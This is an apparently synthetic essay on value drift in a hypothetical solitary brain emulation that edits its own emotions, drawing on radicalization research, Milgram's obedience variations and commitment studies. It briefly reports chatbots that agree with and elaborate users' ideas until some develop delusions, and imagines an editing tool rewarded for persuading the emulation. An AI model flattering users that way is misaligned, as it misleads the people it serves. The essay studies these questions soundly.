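# Which human mechanisms of value drift would survive in a solitary, self-editing brain emulation

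## The emulation, its editing cycle and the test put to each mechanism

Whole brain emulation, or mind uploading, is the hypothetical copying of a particular human brain into a computer model detailed enough to think and act as that person would. Much of the writing about it is on whether the copy would be conscious and whether it would be the same person as the original. Another question is what would become of the copy afterwards. Its mind would consist of data that it might learn to rewrite. It could then turn down a mood or a craving directly, where a biological human has to rely on habit, therapy or drugs. It might end up with values that it would have found repellent at the start, even if each change looked sensible when it was made.

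Psychologists who study cults, extremist groups and everyday self-deception have described many escalation mechanisms, processes in which taking one step makes a further step in the same direction more likely. Some plainly involve other people, as when a recruiter asks for a slightly larger favour than last time or a group admires its most extreme member. Others seem to need nobody else, as when a man finds reasons for what he has already done. Roughly speaking, an emulation that lives alone and edits itself may escape the first kind and remain open to the second, but this depends on what each mechanism needs in order to work, which is often less obvious than it looks. Nobody has built such an emulation, so any claim about it is an inference from human evidence and formal models.

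### What an emulation is, and how far off a human one is

"Emulation" has a stricter meaning than "simulation". *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) takes the distinction from a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A simulation matches a system's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, by whatever means. An emulation matches them by implementing the same internal causal dynamics, at some chosen level of biophysical detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary, which may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will most likely make one up, whereas an emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

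This distinction matters for value drift because experiments on guilt or self-justification in humans are relevant to an uploaded person only if the same processes produce the behaviour in both. The diary model could write movingly about guilt without any internal process that plays the role guilt plays in a person, and then the human findings would apply to it only by luck.

The emulation also has to be very good. Zanichelli and colleagues grade brain models on several scales. One runs from no learning at all to learning over years, and another from no personality traits to a complete profile. A third measures plasticity, the brain's capacity to change its own connections, from a completely static network to one that grows and prunes connections as a living brain does. A model with fixed connections could not even form a habit. An uploaded person whose values could drift over decades would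 have to be at or near the top of all three scales.

Present technology is nowhere near this. The largest piece of human brain mapped down to its synapses is about one cubic millimetre of temporal cortex, which Zanichelli and colleagues put at 0.00007% of the whole, and human proofreaders had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 identified cells. A wiring diagram is also not enough. In the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, doctoral student Davy Deng points out that scientists still have not managed to emulate the brain activity of a one-millimetre worm, although its complete wiring diagram is well established. Most current models also leave out neuromodulation, the chemical signalling that adjusts how whole circuits respond. Human moods depend heavily on it, so this omission matters for studying boredom or loneliness. In May 2026 the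 Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* put a human emulation "likely a few decades away". One of the institute's investigators co-wrote the 2025 report, so this estimate is hardly an independent check on it.

### What "solitary" rules out, and what it leaves

A solitary emulation has no contact with any other mind. Nobody sends it messages, reads its output or watches it work. No other emulation is running, not even a copy of itself, because a running copy would be another mind it could talk to.

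Human hermits are rarely this isolated. Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber, lived in a cabin in the wilderness, but he could still reach his enemies by mail, and he sent letter bombs over eighteen years. *Mechanisms of Political Radicalization* (McCauley and Moskalenko, 2008) counts him among the relatively rare people who radicalize and act alone, but also relates him to a larger movement of survivalists.

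Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994) imagines something closer. A "Copy" of a man named Paul Durham wakes in a simulated flat where the corridors are deserted and the cyclists in the street are recordings. But the original Durham is outside and can observe the Copy or rerun him from the start with a few things altered. The Copy knows this and makes angry speeches to the original. He therefore has an audience of one and is not solitary by the strict definition.

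An emulation in strict solitude still remembers people and can imagine what they would think of it. It has records, including its own notes and a log of every change it has made to itself, and software tools for doing its work and making edits. A program that can hold a conversation should count as company, because otherwise the case becomes too unclear to reason about. The emulation may also keep saved copies, which are complete earlier states of its mind, stored but not running. A saved copy holds everything the earlier self cared about, but it cannot object to anything until someone starts it, which ends the solitude.

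### The editing cycle

Suppose an emulation of a mathematician goes into isolation to work on a proof that may take decades. Before it starts, it promises its family that it will write them an account of each year, in a file they may never open, and that after ten years it will stop and seriously consider whether to go on.

Some months in, the work slows. What the emulation then does has five steps.

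1. It notices a fault. Its attention slides away from the proof by the middle of the day, and it puts this down to boredom.
2. It proposes an edit, a deliberate change to its own mind: boredom is to have two thirds of its present strength.
3. It saves a copy of itself and applies the edit.
4. It evaluates the result. It works for a month, compares the pages finished with those of the month before, and asks itself whether it still feels like the same person.
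5. It keeps the edit or undoes it.

The boredom edit passes easily, because output is up and nothing seems to be missing. A year or two later the emulation notices that it spends whole evenings on old conversations, so it runs the cycle again and removes loneliness. It then writes shorter yearly accounts for the family, and eventually stops writing them. Now it feels guilty whenever it passes the file. The guilt takes up working hours, and nobody is there to read an account anyway, so it lowers the guilt. When the promised review comes due in the tenth year, the emulation remembers it but does not find it pressing.

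Each of the three edits addresses a real complaint, and the emulation could point to a measurable gain from each. The emulation accepts or rejects edits using a set of values and feelings, which we can call its judge. It is easy to miss that this judge changes between the second step and the fourth. When the emulation proposes to lower its boredom, its judge still includes that boredom, which is sometimes a useful sign that a line of work has gone stale. By the time it evaluates the result, its judge has lost part of that signal. The old puzzle of the pacifist offered pills that each weaken his pacifism a little depends on the same kind of change.

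Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, argued in *Changing Emotions* (2009) that emotions would be among the most dangerous things to meddle with: "Make the wrong shift, and you won't want to change back." In another essay from the same month, he warned that someone altering their own brain might not notice their goals shifting slightly at a time while the brain settled into a new emotional balance. The warning rests on how the human brain is designed. Each part relies on the others working as usual, so a change to one can unintentionally upset others.

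This argument is based on how brains evolved, and no experiment supports it. Ordinary life also seems to shift people's goals slightly all the time, without surgery or software, but that doesn't undermine the warning. It means that unnoticed drift is familiar in humans, and that evidence about people has some bearing on the emulation. Unlike them, the emulation can also change the feelings themselves, quickly and by choice.

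Yudkowsky also gives a reason to doubt that the cycle could run as smoothly as it does for the mathematician, which is that some changes are far more complicated to carry out than to name. His example is a change of sex that reaches the brain as well as the body. It would mean rearranging billions of neurons and trillions of synapses, and would leave the person with memories laid down by circuits that no longer exist in their old form. He allows that adding one new emotion might be a lot easier, or a lot harder if it led into uncharted territory. The example of the mathematician assumes that boredom has something like a dial, and that the dial changes little else. Nobody knows whether it does. The assumption favours the emulation, because if real edits also changed related feelings, it would have to deal with those side effects too.

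Peer, a Copy in Egan's novel, lives like this and starts rewriting his own enthusiasms. He helps the reader picture such an emulation but provides no evidence about how one would change, since Egan decided how Peer would turn out.

### Drift, learning and growth

In this report, value drift means cumulative change in what a person cares about that the person would have rejected at the start if shown where it led. Several parts of this definition need defending.

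Value drift is a change in what a person cares about, so most learning doesn't count. If the mathematician discovers that the theorem is false and loses interest in proving it, its wants have changed because its beliefs have, and its values may be unchanged. A change of position can have the same effect. Durham badly wanted the experiment to go ahead, but his Copy wants to be shut down within minutes of waking. Nobody has edited the Copy, who wants to stop because he had been counting on being the one who stayed outside.

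The definition also allows for growth. Years of solitary work might make the mathematician more patient and less envious of its rivals, and the person who went into isolation would presumably have been delighted. Even the first edit, taken alone, may count as growth, since plenty of people would accept a little less boredom for the sake of a project they love. But if that same person were shown the emulation in its eleventh year, when it has not thought of its family for months and regards its promises to them as an administrative matter, they would presumably recoil, as most people would. If so, drift has occurred, even though there may be no single edit at which it happened and every version of the emulation may have approved of the next.

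Yudkowsky accepts that human beings cannot keep exactly their present emotions forever. He thinks that random replacements would be bad on average, infers that there must be criteria separating good emotional changes from bad ones, and ends the essay by asking what they are. One answer is to let the starting person decide, but that gives a veto to the version of the person who knows least about the life in question. Twelve-year-olds shown a typical evening of their adult lives might well reject it, and they would often be wrong to. Such a veto can also be cruel. In Egan's story, after four Copies have chosen to end themselves, the original Durham disables the exit for the fifth and leaves a note expressing confidence that the Copy will accept the situation with dignity.

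Letting the person at the end decide would be worse, however. An emulation able to edit its feelings could make itself content with everything, including that edit, so we could learn nothing from its approval. The starting person may be ignorant or squeamish, but no edit has yet affected their verdict. It seems best to define drift by that verdict and leave open whether drift in this sense is always bad.

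### Twelve mechanisms of radicalization

Research on terrorism offers a good list of candidate mechanisms. McCauley and Moskalenko collected twelve by which individuals, groups and whole publics become more extreme in support of a conflict between groups. They suspected that the same mechanisms matter in cult recruiting, thought reform and military training, and they did not assume that their list was complete. Eighteen years later, *Twelve Mechanisms of Radicalization to Terrorism* (Moskalenko and McCauley, 2026) dropped splits within a group from the list and added social disconnection.

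| Level | Mechanism in 2008 | What drives it | In the 2026 list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | Personal victimization | Revenge for harm to oneself or one's own people | Yes, as personal grievance |
| Individual | Political grievance | Anger at political events or trends | Yes |
| Individual | The slippery slope | Small acts, and the reasons found for them, lead to larger ones | Yes |
| Individual | The power of love | Ties to friends, lovers or relatives already in the group | Yes |
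| Group | Extremity shift | Discussion among people who lean the same way | Yes |
| Group | Cohesion under isolation and threat | Comrades become the only source of moral certainty | Yes, as the power of isolated groups over social reality |
| Group | Competition for the same supporters | Rival groups outbid each other | Yes, under intergroup competition |
| Group | Competition with the state (condensation) | Repression drives out all but the most committed | Yes, under intergroup competition |
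| Group | Competition within the group (fissioning) | Internal rivalry splits the group | Not named |
| Mass | Jujitsu politics | An enemy's attack rallies the public | Yes, as perceived external threat |
| Mass | Hate | Long conflict makes the enemy seem less than human | Yes |
| Mass | Martyrdom | A death for the cause persuades onlookers | Yes |
| Individual | (absent) | Social disconnection ("unfreezing") opens a person to new ideas and new comrades | New |

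In their 2008 article, McCauley and Moskalenko claim that ten of the twelve mechanisms depend on group identification and reaction to a perceived threat to one's own group. They call the other two, the slippery slope and the extremity shift in like-minded groups, relatively autonomous. The extremity shift needs no enemy, but it still needs a group, so only the slippery slope might operate in a person who is alone. In the slippery slope, a person adopts new beliefs to make sense of past behaviour, and those beliefs then support more extreme behaviour. Even here, McCauley and Moskalenko mostly have in mind people working their way into an organization that sets them tasks.

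The count of ten mechanisms in twelve does not show that solitude would remove ten twelfths of the danger. McCauley and Moskalenko define radicalization as movement towards support for intergroup conflict, so groups feature prominently among its causes largely because of the choice of subject. A list of the ways people slide into overwork, or into a private obsession, would look quite different. The count also comes from a classification based on case histories and laboratory findings, which does not measure how much each mechanism contributes. McCauley and Moskalenko say that data on personal victimization are hard to come by.

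In every individual path to terrorism they know of, several mechanisms were at work, and they expect the most powerful radicalization to involve the most mechanisms, reinforcing one another. If that is true of drift in general, removing the social mechanisms might weaken the private ones too. But "unfreezing", which is also on the list, suggests the more worrying possibility that isolation could itself contribute to drift, since losing company loosens a person's existing views. In the human cases, new comrades then supply the replacements. An emulation would be extremely isolated and have no comrades, so any replacements would have to come from its own thinking.

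### The test

The test for each mechanism is whether the emulation's situation removes, keeps or increases its required inputs. These are the things the mechanism needs in order to work, such as an audience, a free choice or an unpleasant state of arousal. A mechanism should vanish if solitude removes an input that nothing can replace. It should weaken if the missing input only adds force, or if a poorer substitute is available, such as, perhaps, the memory of an absent friend. It should remain if all its inputs are still there, and it may intensify if the power to edit supplies more of an input than ordinary life does.

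Applying this test takes care, because two mechanisms can produce the same behaviour from different inputs. For example, someone may argue for a position he does not hold and afterwards find it more convincing. This may be dissonance reduction, in which he changes his attitude to relieve the discomfort of having acted against it, or self-perception, in which he infers his attitude from his own conduct as an outside observer would. Only dissonance reduction requires discomfort, so an emulation that had turned its discomfort down might have altered that mechanism without affecting self-perception.

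Other people also restrain value drift, and the test has to account for that. McCauley and Moskalenko note that when the Irish Republican Army widened its range of targets beyond what its sympathizers would accept, it would apologize and narrow the range again, at least for a while. The mathematician has no sympathizers to lose, and the sister who would have telephoned in the third year to ask what was going on is no longer there. A mechanism may therefore be no stronger in the emulation than in human beings and still make its values drift further.

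The confidence a verdict deserves depends on how the mechanism's inputs were identified. The best evidence is an experiment in which researchers removed an input and the effect disappeared. Case histories are weaker because in a real life the inputs arrive together and nobody can remove one to see what happens. A formal model can show that a process would run under stated assumptions, but it can't show whether any mind satisfies them. Even the best experiments involve much less solitude than the emulation's. A volunteer who fills in a questionnaire alone in a closed room has grown up among people, knows that a researcher will read the answers, and is going home to company that evening. An effect that persists under these conditions has survived only an hour or so without onlookers.

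## Recruiters, authorities and graded requests

Recruitment is the most obviously social way of changing someone by small steps, and whether solitude would end it depends on what a recruiter contributes. McCauley and Moskalenko's *Individual and Group Mechanisms of Radicalization* draws on interviews with former members of terrorist groups to describe the usual order of tasks. A newcomer first carries unimportant information or acts as a lookout. Later the group asks him to deliver a weapon, then to drive a senior member to a meeting, and finally trusts him with a gun or a bomb. Each task is only slightly riskier and more harmful than the one before.

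The group would set a newcomer small tasks even if he arrived ready to kill, because it needs to find out whether he is reliable before he learns anything that could hurt it. The gradual careers of terrorists are therefore weak evidence that people can be led to violence only gradually. McCauley and Moskalenko themselves mention Wafa Idriss, the first female Palestinian suicide bomber, who seems to have carried out her attack within two weeks of deciding on it, though they think such cases are uncommon.

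The career of Adrian Mikhailov, a Russian student radical of the 1870s, illustrates the recruiter's contribution. The blog Vridar retells it from McCauley and Moskalenko's book *Friction*. Mikhailov wanted to live among the peasants and win them over peacefully, so he trained as a blacksmith. His comrades in St Petersburg instead made him the coachman in an attempt to free a prisoner. When the attempt failed, he asked to return to the countryside, but they refused because they had too much work and too few people. He drove again in a more ambitious rescue, which also failed, and they again refused to let him go. He next drove the coach for the assassination of a general.

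His comrades decided what the next step was and when it would happen. They justified it by being short of people and rewarded him with their company, which he valued so much that he called them a family. They also made it hard to leave, because leaving meant letting down people he felt loyal to.

It is less clear that they changed what he cared about. Mikhailov later wrote warmly about his time with the peasants and drily about the conspiracies, which suggests that his conduct had changed much more than his values. A recruiter can apparently get someone to do terrible things while leaving their values more or less intact, and that would not be value drift. But this distinction offers an emulation little protection, because the act would be an edit to its own mind. If somebody talked it into turning down its guilt, its values might change even if it never came to agree with them.

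### Milgram's variations

In a life like Mikhailov's, the next step, the justification and the losses from leaving all come at once. Stanley Milgram came closer to separating them in his obedience experiments at Yale in 1961 and 1962, because he repeated the same procedure many times, changing one element or another.

A volunteer came for what he believed was a study of memory and met an actor posing as a second volunteer. A rigged draw made the real volunteer the "teacher" and the actor the "learner". The teacher tested the learner on pairs of words and punished each mistake with an electric shock, using a machine whose switches ran from 15 to 450 volts in steps of 15. The experimenter told him to go up one switch for every mistake. The shocks were fake, but the teacher did not know this. In *The Perils of Obedience*, Milgram writes that the learner grunted at 75 volts, demanded to be let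 out at 150, screamed at 285 and soon afterwards fell silent. If the teacher hesitated, the experimenter had four set replies, ranging from a request to continue to a statement that the teacher had no other choice. Twenty-five of forty teachers went up to 450 volts. Psychiatrists whom Milgram had asked for predictions expected about one person in a thousand to do so.

These teachers faced both a finely graded sequence and a man giving orders, so we can't tell from the standard version which of the two mattered. In *Meta-Milgram*, Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014) used Milgram's own notes and data sheets to compare 21 of his versions. Seven of them directly concern the recruiter. All the "fellow volunteers" in the table were actors.

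| Version | Who proposed the increases | Teachers who reached 450 volts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, with audible protests | The experimenter, in the room | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
| Peer in charge | A fellow volunteer to whom the experimenter had given authority | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| Recorded instructions | The absent experimenter, through a recording | 15 of 40 (37.5%) |
| Experimenter leaves | The experimenter, before he left | 9 of 40 (22.5%) |
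| Peer suggests | A fellow volunteer with no authority | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Group choice | Two fellow volunteers, whom the teacher could overrule | 7 of 40 (17.5%) |
| Free choice | Nobody | 1 of 40 (2.5%) |

In the version where an ordinary man proposes the increases, the experimenter leaves the room, supposedly for a phone call, and lets the volunteers choose the shocks. The second actor then suggests going up one switch for each mistake and urges the teacher to keep to this. Four of the twenty teachers did so to the end.

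In the free-choice version, the experimenter stayed in the room but told the teacher to use any switch he liked on each of thirty trials, taking care to mention the highest switches as well as the lowest. The average shock was under 60 volts. Twenty-eight of the forty teachers never went above 75 volts, where the learner first grunted, and thirty-eight never went above 150, where he first protested loudly. One of the other two reached 450 volts.

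### Does each step justify the next?

McCauley and Moskalenko regard the four teachers in twenty as a striking case of people radicalizing themselves. Since the experimenter and his authority had gone, they reason that something else must have made these teachers keep raising the voltage, and they suggest self-justification. Someone who decides that 315 volts is wrong has to explain why 300 was acceptable, and it is more comfortable to conclude that 315 is acceptable too, which would be dissonance reduction. If they are right, the emulation could drift in the same way with nobody there to push it.

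This reading overlooks the pressure on the teacher. After the experimenter left, another man sitting beside the teacher proposed the first increase and kept proposing more. In the free-choice version, nobody did this. The teachers had the same machine, with the same fine gradation, and most of them began with the same harmless shocks. If giving one shock were enough to draw people on to a slightly stronger one, many of the forty should have kept raising the level. Some may have raised it a little, but almost all of them stopped at or before the learner's first loud protest.

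The group-choice version is an even better comparison. Three teachers each named a shock level and the lowest of the three counted, so the volunteer could hold the level down by naming a low number. His two companions spoke first and always went higher. Seven of forty volunteers followed them to the highest level, compared with one of forty in a separate group who chose unprompted. Both groups were free to choose, and the main difference was that one heard other people propose higher shocks.

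McCauley and Moskalenko could reasonably reply to this that self-justification operates only once a question has been raised. A teacher who has given 45 volts, and who is free to give 45 again, has no occasion to ask himself whether 60 would be wrong, so his earlier shocks justify only more of the same. Once a companion suggests 60, those earlier shocks make it awkward to refuse. Self-justification might therefore have helped move the four teachers to higher voltages after all. But this reply gives up the claim that would most worry a solitary emulation, which is that a graded sequence is enough to make people escalate. On the amended view, small steps weaken resistance to a proposal to escalate, but something else has to prompt the proposal.

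Even the amended view goes beyond the evidence. The four teachers may simply have deferred to a confident companion. Self-justification is a claim about attitudes, and McCauley and Moskalenko acknowledge that Milgram recorded what his teachers did, not how their attitudes changed. He also never ran a version that kept the orders but removed the gradation, for instance by starting at 300 volts, so his data can't show how much the small steps added. Psychologists have often read the experiment as a repeated foot-in-the-door, in which agreeing to a small request makes a larger one harder to refuse. Grzyb and Doliński, in *Perpetrator as a Potential Victim*, find this idea worth considering but note that nobody had yet demonstrated it.

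A simpler explanation of the low figure of 20%, from Haslam and colleagues, is that nobody with authority had told these teachers to raise the shocks. In the three versions without such a direction, 12% of teachers reached 450 volts, compared with 49% in the rest. This was the strongest effect in their analysis. Eleven of twenty teachers followed the companion once the experimenter had put him in charge, so being an ordinary man did not make him ineffective.

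The groups are small, and if two of the four teachers who continued had stopped, the 20% would have been 10%. Haslam and colleagues add that some participants doubted the shocks were real, and that tape recordings show the experimenter often went beyond his script. Still, the drop from 25 in 40 to 1 in 40 is too large for these problems to explain entirely.

Orders also make it unpleasant to stop. Milgram thought many of his teachers went on because breaking off would have made them feel arrogant and rude. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025) cites an analysis by Raphaël Künstler that supports him. In versions of the experiment where teachers could stop without a clash with the experimenter, an average of 11.25% went to the end, compared with an average of 54.61% where stopping meant a clash. The pressure is not limited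 to the 1960s. In Grzyb and Dolinski's own experiment, with Polish volunteers and a board that ended at 150 volts, 36 of 40 people in the classic role pressed every switch.

A solitary emulation has nobody to offend by refusing, and nobody to tell it that the procedure requires it to go on. Milgram remarks that only a person living in isolation never has to respond to the commands of others. This is good news, but there are two reasons not to take too much comfort from the free-choice result.

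Unlike Milgram's teachers, who had nothing to gain from a stronger shock, the mathematician stands to gain from nearly every edit because it wants to finish the proof. When the work slows, it will think of the next edit unprompted, as it did with boredom, loneliness and guilt. A closer analogue would be an experiment, which Milgram never ran, in which the teachers chose the shock level freely and earned a little more for each increase.

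The teachers could also hear the learner. When he was in another room and did not cry out, 65% of them went to the maximum shock. When the teacher had to hold the learner's hand down on a metal plate, 30% did, and when the learner was a friend or relative, only three of twenty did. The mathematician's family have the most to lose from its edits, but it can't hear them, so solitude removes the victim's protests as well as the experimenter's orders.

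### Attackers without a group

A few people become terrorists without a recruiter, so recruiters are not indispensable. McCauley and Moskalenko (2013) bring together several studies of these people in *Toward a Profile of Lone Wolf Terrorists*. Ramon Spaaij examined 88 cases from fifteen Western countries and found that lone attackers tended to have few friends and were likely to suffer from some psychological disturbance. Paul Gill and colleagues collected 119 cases and found no single profile, although many of the attackers seemed socially isolated. Jeff Gruenewald and colleagues compared lone killers on the American far right with those who killed as members of groups. The loners were more often mentally ill and had more often been through a separation, a divorce or the death of a partner.

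In this literature, "alone" usually means that nobody else took part in the attack, whatever contact the attacker had with others in the years before. Gill's collection even includes isolated pairs and some people with loose ties to a group. Vera Zasulich, who shot the governor of St Petersburg after he had a student prisoner flogged, had moved in activist circles for years, though she looks like a lone attacker because no organization sent her. She planned the shooting with a friend who was to kill a second official, and the two women drew lots for their targets. She had also asked through her contacts whether any group meant to act, and she went ahead only when none did.

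McCauley and Moskalenko offer indirect evidence on what drove the attackers who really did have few ties. They use American data on 83 assassins and would-be assassins and 41 school attackers, most of whom acted alone. Among the assassins, 67% had a grievance and 44% had depression or despair. Among the school attackers, the figures were 81% and 78%. Nearly all the school attackers and almost half the assassins had experienced unfreezing through a serious loss, such as a bereavement or a failure. Most in both groups had experience with weapons. McCauley and Moskalenko argue that a grievance provides the motive, while depression and loss leave a person with less to give up.

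This is suggestive, but it cannot show that isolation causes escalation. The data cover people who attacked or nearly did, and leave out the far larger number of lonely, depressed and aggrieved people who never hurt anyone. The same disorder may also cause both the isolation and the violence. McCauley and Moskalenko describe a second and probably rarer kind of lone attacker, with good social ties and no sign of disorder, who feels the suffering of others unusually strongly. Zasulich is one of their examples. So isolation may contribute to escalation without a recruiter, but it isn't necessary for it.

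None of these people was solitary in the way the emulation would be. They had enemies, newspapers and, in recent cases, the internet, and the ideas that moved them mostly came from other people. Their histories show that a person can go to extremes without anyone assigning the tasks, but not that this could happen in a world without other people.

In one of the cases, Humam al-Balawi, a Jordanian doctor, wrote militant posts online for years. By late 2008 he was telling his wife that he wanted to go and fight, but for months he did nothing about it. Then Jordanian intelligence recruited him as a double agent and sent him to Pakistan, where he met militants who could supply a bomb. He used it to kill himself and eight intelligence officers. His father believed he would have stayed at his computer forever if the agents had left him alone. McCauley and Moskalenko conclude that a motive is not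 enough without means and opportunity, and that most people with radical opinions never act on them.

Al-Balawi needed two intelligence services and a militant group to get from an opinion to an act. A lack of such helpers holds back most human extremists, but an emulation with an editor would have the means to act on its opinions from the first day. If it came to believe that it would be better off without guilt, it could remove its guilt within an hour.

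### A tool that recommends the next edit

Strict solitude allows software, and the mathematician would presumably want plenty of it for something as delicate as editing a mind. Suppose the editor logs past edits, counts the pages finished each week and displays a suggestion that a further small reduction in guilt would save about forty working hours a year. The tool can't hold a conversation, so it doesn't count as company. But it presents the emulation with a next step and a justification for taking it, at a time set by the software. If a chart shows output rising after each edit, the emulation also gets a reward. The main thing missing is a social penalty for leaving, because there is nobody to offend by closing the window.

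Milgram's closest test of such impersonal direction was the version in which the experimenter left and a recording gave the instructions. Fifteen of forty teachers went to the end. Nine of forty did so when he left without a recording, but Haslam and colleagues treat the two versions as equivalent, so the recording may not explain the difference. Both figures are far above the one in forty who went to the highest shock level when free to choose. Instructions seem to keep much of their force after the person who gave them has left the room. The teachers knew, however, that the experimenter was real and that they could reach him by phone, while an emulation would know that its software was only software. It might well still defer to a plan it had written in its first year, especially if the tool kept presenting the next item.

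An editor that applied its suggestions by default would be more dangerous than one that left the emulation to apply them. In another of Milgram's versions, the volunteer only read out the words while a fellow volunteer pressed the switches, and 37 of 40 stayed until the end. When sixteen teachers refused to follow the ordinary man's suggestions, he took over the switches himself. Gibson (2019) reports in *The Obedience Experiments* that the man reached 450 volts in eleven of those sessions. Most of the teachers who failed to stop him protested a good deal. Those who did stop him seem to have done it physically, for example by unplugging the machine or holding him back. Refusing to press a switch was evidently easier than interrupting someone else who was pressing it. People may not be as slow to interrupt a program as they were to interrupt a person, but it still seems wise to have the emulation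 start every edit itself.

A tool that could argue its case would end the strict solitude, but people would probably build one. People already have some experience with such tools. Since 2025, psychiatrists and other researchers have described people whose strange beliefs grew over long conversations with chatbots, in some cases into delusions. In many of these accounts, the person brings the idea, and the chatbot agrees with it and elaborates. This differs from recruitment as Mikhailov knew it, because his comrades had a particular outcome in mind. A chatbot that mostly agrees doesn't need one, since it can justify whatever beliefs the user's own interests lead to.

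The evidence is thin and consists largely of individual cases that were noticed because they went badly, so it doesn't show how often this happens among the many people who use chatbots. Some of those affected may already have been falling ill and talked to the chatbot for hours because of it. Unlike a self-editing emulation, they also couldn't directly turn down their own doubt after agreeing that it was holding them back.

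In strict solitude, recruitment by another person disappears as a mechanism of drift. The evidence for this is fairly good for this subject. When Milgram stopped telling volunteers to increase the shocks, nearly all of the escalation disappeared, although none of them was editing a mind. Two weaker substitutes for a recruiter remain. The emulation may follow old instructions, including its own, and it will keep thinking of further edits because it wants to get on with the work.

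If the emulation has a persuasive tool, the mechanism remains and may intensify. The tool would have a complete record of which arguments had worked before, and each edit the emulation accepted could make it easier to persuade again. That the mechanism would intensify is conjecture, because no experiment has put a person in this position. Much would depend on how the designers scored the tool. Rewarding it for every suggestion the emulation accepted would give it an incentive close to a recruiter's. The designers could avoid this by building a tool that answers only when asked and lists an edit's likely drawbacks.

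## Public commitment and the imagined audience

People can also commit themselves to a course without a recruiter, by telling others about it. Suppose a woman announces to her friends that she has given up meat. They will remember, so if she orders a steak next month she will look weak or insincere. They will also ask why she gave it up, and the reasons she gives may apply to more than meat. After arguing over several dinners that it is wrong to kill animals, she may find it awkward to go on buying leather shoes. Having to defend her decision can therefore lead her to extend it, whereas her friends' memory and her reputation would only hold her to it.

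Commitments work because people want to act in line with both their picture of themselves and the picture they present to others, according to *Commitment and Consistency*, a research review by Isenberg and Brauer (2022). The review reports that public commitments change behaviour more than private ones because they make people more accountable. Commitments are also stronger when people feel they made them freely, when making them took action, and when that action is hard to reverse. None of these three conditions requires an onlooker. A self-editing emulation meets the first two, and meets the third to the extent that its edits are hard to undo.

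Most of this research comes from the study of compliance, so somebody is nearly always asking the volunteers to do something, such as sign a petition, answer a survey or pledge money. Even a "private" commitment is usually one that a researcher hears about. To learn what would be left in solitude, we need to study people who make commitments that nobody else could ever see.

### The erased answer

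Deutsch and Gerard (1955), in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, came close to this. They borrowed a task from the psychologist Solomon Asch, in which a volunteer says which of three lines matches a fourth in length. The right answer is easy to see, but the other people in the room are actors who sometimes all give the same wrong answer.

The version most useful for our purposes replaced the actors with lights. Students at New York University sat behind partitions, answered by pressing buttons and watched lights that supposedly showed the answers of three others. An accomplice controlled the lights and made them all show the same wrong answer in 12 of every 18 trials. Each student went through two series, one with the lines in view and one from memory, and so had 24 chances to adopt the others' wrong answer. Some students wrote down their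 own answer before the lights came on.

| What the student wrote | Who would see it | Students | Average errors that followed the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nobody | 13 | 5.92 |
| An answer on an erasable pad, wiped after each trial | Nobody | 11 | 3.90 |
| An answer on an unsigned sheet, thrown away after the first series | Nobody | 11 | 1.37 |
| An answer on a signed sheet | The experimenter | 13 | 1.38 |

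The erasable pad cut these errors by about a third, although the experimenters had made it clear to the students that nobody else would ever know what they had written. The signed sheet cut them by about three quarters, so the private act had a little under half the effect of the public one.

Deutsch and Gerard suggest that the pad worked because it stopped students from misremembering their first judgement once they had seen what the others said, and because writing that judgement down made it less tentative. Both effects would carry over to an emulation with a notebook.

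The unsigned sheet is harder to explain, because it worked as well as the signed one even though nobody was going to collect it. Deutsch and Gerard had a "hunch" that writing in a form that stayed on the page felt public, as if others could see it. But the sheet also kept a student's earlier answers in front of him until the series ended, and this record of what he had seen for himself might have steadied him without any thought of a reader. The experiment can't separate these explanations. If the record alone is enough, a log that nobody else will ever read could hold the emulation quite strongly to its earlier judgments. If the effect depends on a vague feeling that someone might look, the log should have little effect on an emulation that knows for certain that nobody will.

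The groups were small, and the students were judging the lengths of lines, which is very different from deciding whether to keep one's guilt. They also had to resist other people's answers, and the emulation would have none to resist. Still, Deutsch and Gerard did measure the effect of commitment without an audience.

In their experiment, commitment worked against drift. The students who wrote something down stayed closer to what they had seen. But a commitment holds people to the position they had when they made it, so the timing matters a great deal. If the mathematician writes before its first edit that it never wants to stop caring about its family, the note may hold it back from drifting, but if it writes after its third edit that guilt was a waste of working hours, that note may hold it to the new position.

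Deutsch and Gerard also suggest that giving in once made it easier to give in again. Students who began with the memory series, where they were less sure of their answers, averaged 5.71 errors over the two series, against 4.12 for those who began with the lines in view. But these students had somebody to give in to, so the result doesn't show that the same thing would happen to a person alone.

### Commitment without an audience

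The social psychologist Charles Kiesler developed an account of commitment that doesn't require an audience. In *A Test of a Model for Commitment* (1966), Kiesler and Sakumura defined commitment as the binding of a person to their acts, and predicted that a large reward for an act would weaken that commitment. They paid people different amounts to do something consistent with their beliefs, then presented everyone with a strong argument for the other side. As predicted, those paid more resisted the argument less. Presumably, those paid very little could explain the act only by their own convictions.

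It is unclear what counts as payment for an emulation. Each edit brings the mathematician more finished pages. If this gain works like money, the mathematician should be less committed to its edits than it looks and fairly easy to talk out of them. But the mathematician seems more likely to regard the pages as its own purpose, since it went into isolation to write them, in which case the gain wouldn't weaken its commitment. Kiesler and Sakumura measured commitment by how well it withstood an opposing argument. In solitude nobody presents one, so even a weak commitment might last for decades.

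Commitments may not bind people very strongly in the first place. In *Commitment and Behavior Change*, Lokhorst, Werner and colleagues (2013) reviewed studies in which people committed to greener habits. They called the idea promising and the results mixed.

### A disproved prophecy

A public commitment should be hardest to abandon just after events have shown it to be mistaken, because that is when retreat is most embarrassing. *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, is the classic study of this situation. They and their paid observers secretly joined a small group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife from the Chicago area who believed that extraterrestrials sent her messages. She had predicted that a great flood would come on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue the faithful. When neither came, Martin reported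 a new message saying that the group had spread so much light that the flood had been called off. According to the book, the committed members kept their faith and began to seek converts, though they had mostly avoided publicity until then.

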